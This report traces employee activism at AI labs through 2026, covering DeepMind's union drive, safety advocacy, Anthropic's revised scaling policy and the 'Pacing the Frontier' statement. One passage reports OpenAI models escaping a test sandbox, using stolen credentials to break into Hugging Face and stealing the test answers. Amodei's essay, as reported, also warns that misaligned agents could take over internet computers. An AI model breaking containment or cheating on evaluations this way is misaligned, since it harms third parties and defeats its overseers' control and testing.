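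By 5 November Google had partly retreated. It said new employees would no longer face restrictions after they left, but it did not change existing contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). It also said it does not apply the restriction to former employees (Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026)). People who signed the old contract have only this assurance, which a later management could abandon. On 1 December, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that the company was also considering amending the old contracts.

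British law already limits such clauses. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employer cannot use a contract to stop workers from making a "protected disclosure", such as evidence of a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. But the Act does little for an employee like Liguori, who complained that her employer was doing something lawful but wrong.

Employees very probably caused this new, though incomplete, company policy. Google changed the terms within weeks of Liguori's resignation, and no customer or government is known to have asked it to. Google also lost little by making the concession, since it had never enforced the clause it dropped.

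### The union's demands

In spring 2026, DeepMind employees who belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted on whether to seek recognition, which would require Google to negotiate with the union as the staff's representative. The union said 98% were in favour. Because only union members voted, and the union did not say how many there were, the result is weak evidence of opinion across the laboratory. In May the employees asked Google to recognise the CWU and a second union, Unite. A recognised union would be the first at a leading AI laboratory, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*.

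The employees wanted Google to stop the US Defense Department and the Israeli military from using its AI, and to restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also asked for an independent ethics body and the right of each employee to refuse to contribute to a project on moral grounds. The union spoke of possible "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini.

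The right to refuse work on moral grounds would change less at Google than the other demands, because managers could still assign the work to someone else. It would mainly spare individual employees from having to choose between their conscience and their job. But if enough people with rare skills refused at once, they would have something close to a veto.

Talks over the following months failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that managers had sent personnel staff who treated the meetings as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and had listened to employees both for and against a union. On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles disputes over union recognition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*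 (2026), summarising a report in WIRED.

Google had meanwhile let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). The agreement lets Prospect talk to employees but does not oblige Google to negotiate with it.

### How the recognition procedure works

A British employer can recognise a union voluntarily. If it does not, the union can use a procedure set out in the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992:

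1. The union asks the employer for recognition in writing.
2. If that fails, the union applies to the committee and shows that at least 10% of the staff it wants to represent are members.
3. The two sides agree on the bargaining unit, which is the group of staff the union would represent, or the committee decides.
4. If most of the unit already belong to the union, the committee can grant recognition without a vote. Otherwise it arranges a ballot of everyone in the unit.
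5. If the union wins, the employer must negotiate with it. If the union loses, it cannot apply again for the same unit for three years.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made the vote easier to win by removing the requirement that at least 40% of the whole unit support the union. The union now needs only a majority of those voting. In a unit of 1,200, it would previously have needed at least 480 votes, but if 500 people vote under the new rule, it can win with 251. The organisers still hope that more than half of the staff will vote, because managers could more easily dismiss a narrow win on a low turnout.

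Reports differ on how many people the unions would represent. Bot Mutiny gives roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn gives 1,200 for the London office. The bargaining unit can be disputed until the two sides agree on it or the committee decides it, which can take time. At the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, the two sides could not agree on who belonged in the British unit, and the committee scheduled a hearing on that question alone (Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026)).

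On 1 December Steinhorn reported that DeepMind's employees would vote "soon". No date or decision by the committee had become public.

### What a recognised union could negotiate

Even if the union won the ballot, Google would not have to discuss its Pentagon contract with it. Under the 1992 Act, an employer that the committee orders to recognise a union must negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. DeepMind has reportedly told staff that they could bargain over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts or technologies they work on. That is broadly what the law would require, although DeepMind seems to have left out pay in general. The union could negotiate over other subjects, including ethics, only if Google agreed. Google would have to negotiate over pay but would not have to accept the union's demands.

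The union has a little more room to act under strike law. British workers are legally protected when they strike after a proper ballot, if the dispute is mainly about matters such as their terms of employment or how the employer divides up work. A strike to make Google cancel a Pentagon contract could fail that test, because a court might call it political. A strike for the right to refuse certain tasks, the smallest of the union's demands, would have a better chance because that right would be a term of employment.

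A union would also give employees a list of members and a way to reach one another outside Google's own channels, many of which the company has closed. One DeepMind researcher told Fortune that staff had never had direct control over projects, and had succeeded by "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough". A union could help them do that again, whatever subjects it could formally bargain over.

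### Have employees lost power since 2018?

Current and former employees told Fortune that they have much less influence than their colleagues had over Maven. The outcomes support this view, since Google gave up the Maven contract in 2018 despite wanting to keep it, but signed the classified Pentagon contract in 2026 on the same day that hundreds of staff asked it not to. However, the reasons they give for their reduced influence do not apply equally to everyone at Google.

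Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, said that cost-cutting across the industry had made workers easier to ignore and harder to organise. That is plausible for engineers in Google's larger divisions. But DeepMind has had no layoffs in years, according to Steinhorn, and its managers worry about researchers leaving. The workers best placed to disrupt Gemini are therefore among those least exposed to layoffs.

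The effect of automation on employees' leverage is harder to judge. If AI can write and maintain software, managers can lose more engineers before their products suffer, and employees who fear replacement are less likely to protest. Liguori argued that employees at the AI laboratories still have leverage, because systems like Gemini need constant maintenance and the companies "cannot afford strikes". Belfield made the same point about technology products in 2020. This argument weakens as AI takes over more of the maintenance. Some of DeepMind's organisers evidently agree, since they want a union before the company can claim that researchers are replaceable too.

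Google's control of internal discussion hurt the April campaign. The company never announced the contract to staff, and one DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues had not heard of the contract or the letter. Employees also say Google bars them from discussing subjects such as ICE on internal forums, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal*. Turner was still able to recruit signers through a DeepMind channel, and Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who publicly called the contract "shameful", still worked there in July.

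Rivals' contracts probably made the largest difference. OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms before Google did, and within days of Google's deal the Pentagon announced agreements with Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and others. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, said the Pentagon would "never again" depend on a single AI supplier. With so many substitutes available, Google's refusal would have affected the Pentagon little. Google also had competitors in 2018, but it could give up Maven then without being punished, whereas in 2026 the government had just tried to drive Anthropic out of federal business.

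Employees seem to have lost bargaining power since 2018 mainly because Google's position changed. Refusing the Pentagon became more dangerous for the company, and managers wanted the business more than before. Employees also applied less pressure. A much smaller share of them signed the letter, and only four people are known to have resigned over military work in 2026, compared with about a dozen over Maven. No large group of DeepMind's researchers has yet stopped work together, so the effect of doing so is unknown, and Liguori told Steinhorn, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

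## Safety advocates inside AI labs, 2015 to early 2026

DeepMind's union organisers want a say in whom their employer supplies. Other employees of AI laboratories worry more about the product, because they think a sufficiently capable AI system could escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe, whoever the customer is. They have mostly asked for more safety research, which managers find much easier to grant than a halt. Some of their supporters hope this research will also help bring about limits on capabilities work, which makes AI systems more able. The 2026 employee statement "Pacing the Frontier" was the most direct test of that hope, but there is also evidence from the decade before it.

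The campaign for safety began largely outside the companies. In January 2015 a conference in Puerto Rico produced an open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI. More than 8,000 people signed it. Belfield lists OpenAI, founded that December, among the groups the AI community set up to influence the technology's effect on society. He thought that by 2020 the activists had helped set the terms that governments used in their AI strategies.

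### The groundwork argument

The technical half of the argument starts with measurement. To find out whether a model could help someone with an undergraduate biology degree make a dangerous virus, a safety team has to build a test. Managers can then promise that no model scoring above a certain level will go on sale without specified safeguards, or that they will not train a stronger model until the safeguards are ready. Competitors can copy the promise, and legislators can make it a legal requirement. Without a test, a company could agree to slow down when AI becomes dangerous, but nobody could check whether that point had been reached.

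A safety team can give its members political influence inside a lab because it has a budget, access to unreleased models and often a say in release decisions. Its members also learn which colleagues share their concerns, which they would need to know before asking for any major sacrifice.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suggested that researchers and laboratories agree in advance on precautions for well-defined situations, including pauses in whole lines of research. She also wanted someone to help researchers act together if they thought their work might kill everyone. She argued that many people in the field already accepted that AI was dangerous but had not acted on it. Her precedents came from science rather than from Google's protests. They included the biologists who halted some genetic experiments in the 1970s and then agreed on rules for them, and the physicist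 Leo Szilárd, who persuaded colleagues to withhold nuclear results that might have helped Germany.

Grace agreed with lc, a pseudonymous forum writer, that people worried about AI had treated any attempt to slow it down as almost taboo. Many of them feared losing the goodwill of capabilities researchers. Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, replied that her proposals varied widely, that many were already happening, and that only some would slow AI progress. For example, a company can add safeguards to a model without delaying the next one.

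By 2025 the debate had shifted to what safety staff should say in public. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025), Bagiński and Buteau asked lab employees who feared extinction from AI to say so openly, and to press their employers to allow it without retaliation. One critic rejected the premise that a ban was the best plan and that the main obstacle to it was that people didn't know how many safety staff wanted one. Another sceptic doubted that more than 50 employees, out of thousands, would call for a stop.

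### Reasons to doubt it

Safety research can improve a product, and revenue from a better product funds more capabilities work. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people judge, about 900 times, which of two short clips looked more like a backflip. They wanted a way to give AI systems goals that are too complicated to write down. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model that continued text into one that followed instructions, which helped make ChatGPT possible. Tests for dangerous capabilities seem less likely to improve products, although a lab that can measure a skill can also train a model to have it.

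A safety team also improves a laboratory's reputation. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) criticizes 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser, for listing jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under "AI Safety" although some looked like lobbying or engineering support. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* uses "safety washing" for low-effort gestures that protect a brand while pushing catastrophic risks aside. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* accuses Anthropic of attracting idealistic staff with public talk about risk while lobbying against binding rules, and urges employees to stop deferring to its chief executive, Amodei, on politics. Staff who joined because they trusted the company's leaders on safety may be slow to protest against them.

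Employees also have a financial reason not to support a limit on training more capable models. Giving up Maven made no visible difference to the value of Google engineers' shares, but a laboratory that stopped this training would lose its next product and perhaps its investors, and its employees' shares would lose much of their value. Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak* notes that large technology companies have mostly kept unions out with generous pay and benefits.

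The most worried employees may leave, and their work then passes to people who worry less. Those who stay to influence decisions may achieve little. Grace suspected that people overrate "having a person with my values doing X". She pointed out that, on the usual argument for AI risk, how someone feels hardly matters if they still switch on a dangerous system. She added that she would "still pay a lot to be in the room".

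### The people who founded Anthropic

In late 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues, partly because they disagreed with its leaders about safety. They founded Anthropic the following year. Nothing suggests that OpenAI slowed down, either to keep them or after they left. It lost some of the people best placed to argue with its managers, much as Hirschman's account of exit would predict.

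Anthropic's founders gained the power to make their own decisions and used it once to hold back a product. They had a working version of Claude in summer 2022 but did not release it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI started the race anyway when it released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023. On the outcome scale, this counts as a delay.

It is doubtful that these departures slowed AI overall. They created a well-funded competitor, Anthropic, that had to train leading models to survive, and this probably sped up capabilities work. But Anthropic also wrote the first company policy that made further development depend on safety tests, something its founders might not have managed at OpenAI.

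### OpenAI's safety team and the letter for Altman

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Keeping the promise would leave less computing power for capabilities work, but the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips. Nobody outside the company could check whether the team received it.

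On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which they said had jobs for all of them, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

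No other letter by technology employees in this period had comparable support or succeeded as quickly. The OpenAI signers met all the conditions for bargaining power in Belfield's analysis, since they were scarce, united and able to leave together the next day. They used this power to restore a chief executive who, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, had led the company away from its cautious origins and towards speed.

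Employees could have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman, fear for their jobs or anger at the board. Nobody can separate these motives now, so it would be unfair to treat the letter as a vote against safety. The board gave its staff almost no explanation for the dismissal, and a law firm's later review found that it had not resulted from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy shares from them in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis endangered that sale.

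OpenAI's founders had given a non-profit board legal authority over the company so that it could put safety before profit. After the staff letter of November 2023, any board that wanted to slow the company's capabilities work would also have to consider whether employees would stay.

Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the safety team and spread its members among other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received anything close to the 20% promised under a company policy that lasted ten months, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about half of the company's roughly 30 people working on long-term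 safety had left.

### Exit agreements and "A Right to Warn"

Kokotajlo had resigned that April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly. The company asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising it for life and from revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting about $1.7 million at risk.

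The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024, the week Leike and Sutskever left. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to shares, though Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take them back. Within a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not take back their shares and released most of them from the ban on criticism. The company kept all its products and customers, so the concession was easy to make, but it was valuable to critics. Former employees very probably caused the change, with help from a reporter and angry colleagues still at the company. DeepMind's staff won a narrower change to a similar clause in 2026.

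Some of those it freed soon used their freedom. On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six did not give their names. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to:

- stop forbidding criticism about risks, or punishing it financially
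- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- support a culture of open criticism that still protects trade secrets
- refrain from retaliating against staff who go public after other channels have failed

The signers wanted the public and regulators to know enough to make their own decisions, and did not ask any company to slow down. This aim fits the groundwork argument well. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, and no leading laboratory is known to have adopted all four principles.

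### From capability tests to legal duties

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the centre tested whether the model could acquire money and copy itself without human help, and found that it could not do so reliably. The testing team, which later became the independent organisation METR, also argued that companies should commit in advance to what they would do if a model passed such tests.

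Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Its "AI Safety Levels" matched each level of dangerous capability with required protections. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and release if it could not put those protections in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI and DeepMind published their own policies within the next eight months. GovAI counts 11 other companies with similar frameworks.

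These policies have changed products. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because its tests could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. The protections included software to screen for dangerous requests and answers, and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic released Opus 4 the same day, as its policy allowed once the protections were in place. By early 2026, no company was known to have stopped training a model because of such a policy.

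Lawmakers then borrowed from the companies' safety frameworks, which GovAI calls a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2025, the European law has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk. Developers choose their own thresholds and can change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

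Research did influence law, and former laboratory employees helped with the early steps. The requirements that carried over into law were mostly duties to test and disclose. California did not write the promise to pause into law, although an earlier bill would have come closer to doing so.

That bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, some of them publicly contradicting their employers. He vetoed it three weeks later, arguing that it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used in risky settings.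 The employees' letter did not change the result, and companies and investors had lobbied hard against the bill.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, gave staff part of what "A Right to Warn" had requested. A developer may not punish covered employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger breaks no other law. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give each person who files a report monthly updates on their response. The 13 signers probably deserve some credit because they had made the case publicly, but an expert group that Newsom convened also recommended whistleblower protection.

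The protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger may not be covered. It also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage through a single incident. It would not protect an employee who objects to a Pentagon contract on moral grounds.

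### How Anthropic weakened its pause commitment

Anthropic's original policy said that its safety levels could require the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force that year, was just as firm. It described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

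Anthropic replaced this promise on 24 February 2026. Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military use the same day, but the new policy is long and detailed, so Anthropic had presumably been preparing it for some time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures the company will take regardless of its rivals from the stricter measures it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic writes of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

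The difference between what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends for the industry is clearest for AI that could automate AI research. When a model reaches that threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, examine its models for dangerous tendencies and publish the findings. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding. It says a developer should make a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals and that no insider, "up to and including the company’s CEO", could use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but does not guarantee that it will meet the standard it recommends.

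| Policy | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | To pause if its safeguards were not ready for the next level of capability |
| May 2025 | Not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards |
| February 2026 | To carry out its own safety plans, and to keep to the stricter standards only where it can be confident that rivals are doing so too |

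Anthropic's reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". In a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

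Many outsiders saw this as a broken promise, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that labs' safety commitments were worthless. In the forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defenders replied that earlier writing on such commitments had allowed for escape clauses and relied on governments to act. A critic found it strange to read a promise to delay "if needed" as lapsing whenever rivals did not delay. The critic has the better case on the wording, because the opening summary of the 2025 policy stated the commitment without any condition about competitors, and Anthropic itself says that its previous policy applied "without regard to" what other developers did.

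Under the new policy, Anthropic also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and aims to have outsiders review these reports. It sets public safety goals too, although it calls them "not hard commitments". All full-time employees receive the plan containing these goals, while the public gets a redacted version. Staff can therefore see what managers have promised and whether they have delivered, although they can hold managers only to goals that managers have set. This information would have helped OpenAI's safety team in 2023.

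Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the refusal to act alone and redefines the threshold for automated research. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly helped to double the rate of AI progress. Doubling is a demanding standard. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and two years' progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Crossing the threshold still does not oblige Anthropic to pause.

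A simple game from Grace's 2022 essay helps in judging Anthropic's argument. Two developers each decide whether to build a powerful AI, and building costs one unit. If either builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs both of them ten units. If there is no disaster, a developer that built alone takes ten units from the other. The first developer's average results are:

| | Rival stops | Rival builds |
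|---|---|---|
| First developer stops | 0 | −10 |
| First developer builds | −1 | −6 |

Each developer does best by copying the other, so a promise to stop makes sense here only if it depends on rivals stopping too. With the other numbers unchanged, a developer should build if the chance of disaster is below 45% and stop if it is above 90%, regardless of what its rival does. Grace stressed that she had made the numbers up. In another of her models, a developer does best by putting everything into safety even when its rival is racing, because the rival benefits from some of that work. Anthropic's reasoning is therefore defensible, but it depends on estimates of risk that the policy does not give.

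If Anthropic is right, its own employees could not secure a lasting pause by persuading Amodei alone, because he would want to be confident that OpenAI and Google were pausing too. Staff would have to organise across companies, as Google and OpenAI employees did over military contracts two days after Anthropic changed its policy.

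## The employee statement on pacing AI and the measures that followed, 2026

In July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller laboratories published a joint statement about pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety measures can keep up. Two of their employers endorsed it, and in November Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model. The signers' success seems limited, because Anthropic's managers had been making the same case before the statement appeared, and their measures will probably slow AI by weeks at most.

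### What the signers asked for

The employee statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked only that the US government support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It argued that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that society might need more time. But competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has yet built the means to slow everyone together.

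The signers did not ask any company to stop or slow down, and they left open what the tools would be and what would justify using them. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some experts had in mind something like nuclear arms control, with each side able to verify what the others were doing. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one.

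This restraint helped the organisers collect signatures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, pointed out that people could sign without believing it was time to slow down or agreeing on how bad the danger was. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the statement "softpedaling". He thought the public would take the phrase "emerging risks" to mean models that sometimes hack other companies, while signers could take it to mean machines that displace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought the signatures justified it.

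Several signers were blunter in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

### A week after the Hugging Face breach

On 21 July, a week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, during a test of their skill at cyberattacks. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and the other a more capable research model. The models found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the open internet, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI realised that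 its models were responsible.

The breach probably persuaded some people to sign, but the argument for pacing AI predated it. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In research published that month, Anthropic argued that the world lacked the tools to deliberately pace the acceleration of AI development, and employees used almost the same words less than eight weeks later.

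The US government had also begun to slow the release of new models, though not their development. In the two months before the statement, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The signers presented their request as building on this kind of oversight.

### Whether this was employee activism

On the first day, 1,134 people had signed the statement, 267 of them anonymously, according to the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*. They included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By mid-September the total was 1,386. Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's xAI was the one conspicuous absence.

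He also reproduced a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures that evening with staff numbers from LinkedIn. Trask put the share of staff who had signed at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The last figure is unreliable because many signers gave their employer only as Google and may not work at DeepMind. Anthropic's share was about twice the share of Google staff who signed the Maven letter in 2018, but signing was much safer at Anthropic because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed.

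Other prominent signers included Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had already discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

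The statement was closer to a joint appeal from an industry to its government than to employee activism in the usual sense. An OpenAI researcher who signed it was agreeing with the company, which had helped write the text, and was asking the company for nothing. Managers also had a commercial reason to welcome the statement, since a limit imposed by governments would bind their competitors too.

Some signers were more clearly activists than others. Google and Meta did not join the official endorsements of the statement, so the 253 Google and Meta employees who signed on the first day went further than their employers had. Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch of DeepMind, who had both publicly criticised Google's Pentagon contract, signed under their own names. Those who signed anonymously evidently saw some risk in being named, even though many executives supported the cause.

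The signers also learned where their competitors' staff stood. Employees had tried to find this out in February, when the Pentagon was negotiating with each company separately. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. He also wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for Washington, but the statement itself did not include this demand on employers.

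### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had signed the statement as an Anthropic employee, announced on 7 September that he was leaving the company. He had spent three years researching model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

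Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were trapped by the belief that they had to build superintelligence first because nobody else would do it as responsibly. He urged researchers at the laboratories to stop telling themselves that "it's happening anyway" and to "call for different conditions".

The resignation prompted two senior colleagues to speak up. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, Anthropic kept developing AI even though its most senior employees were the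 most concerned. Marks blamed commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors, neither of which a resignation could remove.

### Amodei's September essay

Five days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly. He said two things had changed his mind in recent months. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of AI agents could take over many of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

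He also explained why he had seen little point in slowing down in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so extra time would have taught researchers little about aligning powerful systems. He compared studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models were capable enough to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

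Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

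Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. The evaluators matter for the other steps too, because a company is unlikely to keep to a limit if it can't tell whether its competitors are doing the same.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reported that Altman and Musk responded favourably to the proposal. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, reported that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed as well. Both writers distrusted the proposal. Trent regarded warnings of catastrophe as Anthropic's usual marketing and thought that slowing "the frontier" would protect the companies already there. Karpf accepted that Amodei might be sincere but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. He argued that anyone who takes the warnings seriously should want Amodei to have less power, which supports regulation but is not an argument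 against pacing.

### The government's response

President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown, and the government refused to give AI companies relief from antitrust law. The refusal was a serious obstacle to Amodei's second step because competitors who agree to limit output can look like a cartel, even if their purpose is safety. Amodei had warned that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for this reason.

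Washington did act on other parts of the agenda. In September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the White House later backed evaluators with employee-like access across the industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence. The hotline lets the two governments warn each other after an incident, but it does not give them the means to slow AI development in both countries. The July signers therefore received only a small part of what they had requested.

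### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He announced two new measures, which Lotz (2026) summarised in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Under the first measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. The company can still use the new model for other purposes and continue capabilities research with its older ones. Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

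The second is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the next model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary.

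Some readers doubted that the pause was real. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a trick. Outsiders cannot easily rule it out, because only insiders know Anthropic's original schedule. The evaluators who now work inside the company could settle the question if they are free to publish their findings.

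Amodei also proposed a law requiring every frontier company to observe a much longer waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. The law would also require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside each company, and let the government block dangerous training as well as dangerous releases. In most cases, states could pass stricter rules of their own.

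### How much time the measures buy

METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of the software tasks AI can handle was doubling about every 110 days, or 3.6 months. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. At that rate, stopping all progress for 14 days would lose about 0.13 of a doubling (14 divided by 110). If AI would otherwise have reached 20-hour tasks by a certain date, it would instead have reached tasks of about 18 hours, or about 15 hours after a complete stop of six weeks.

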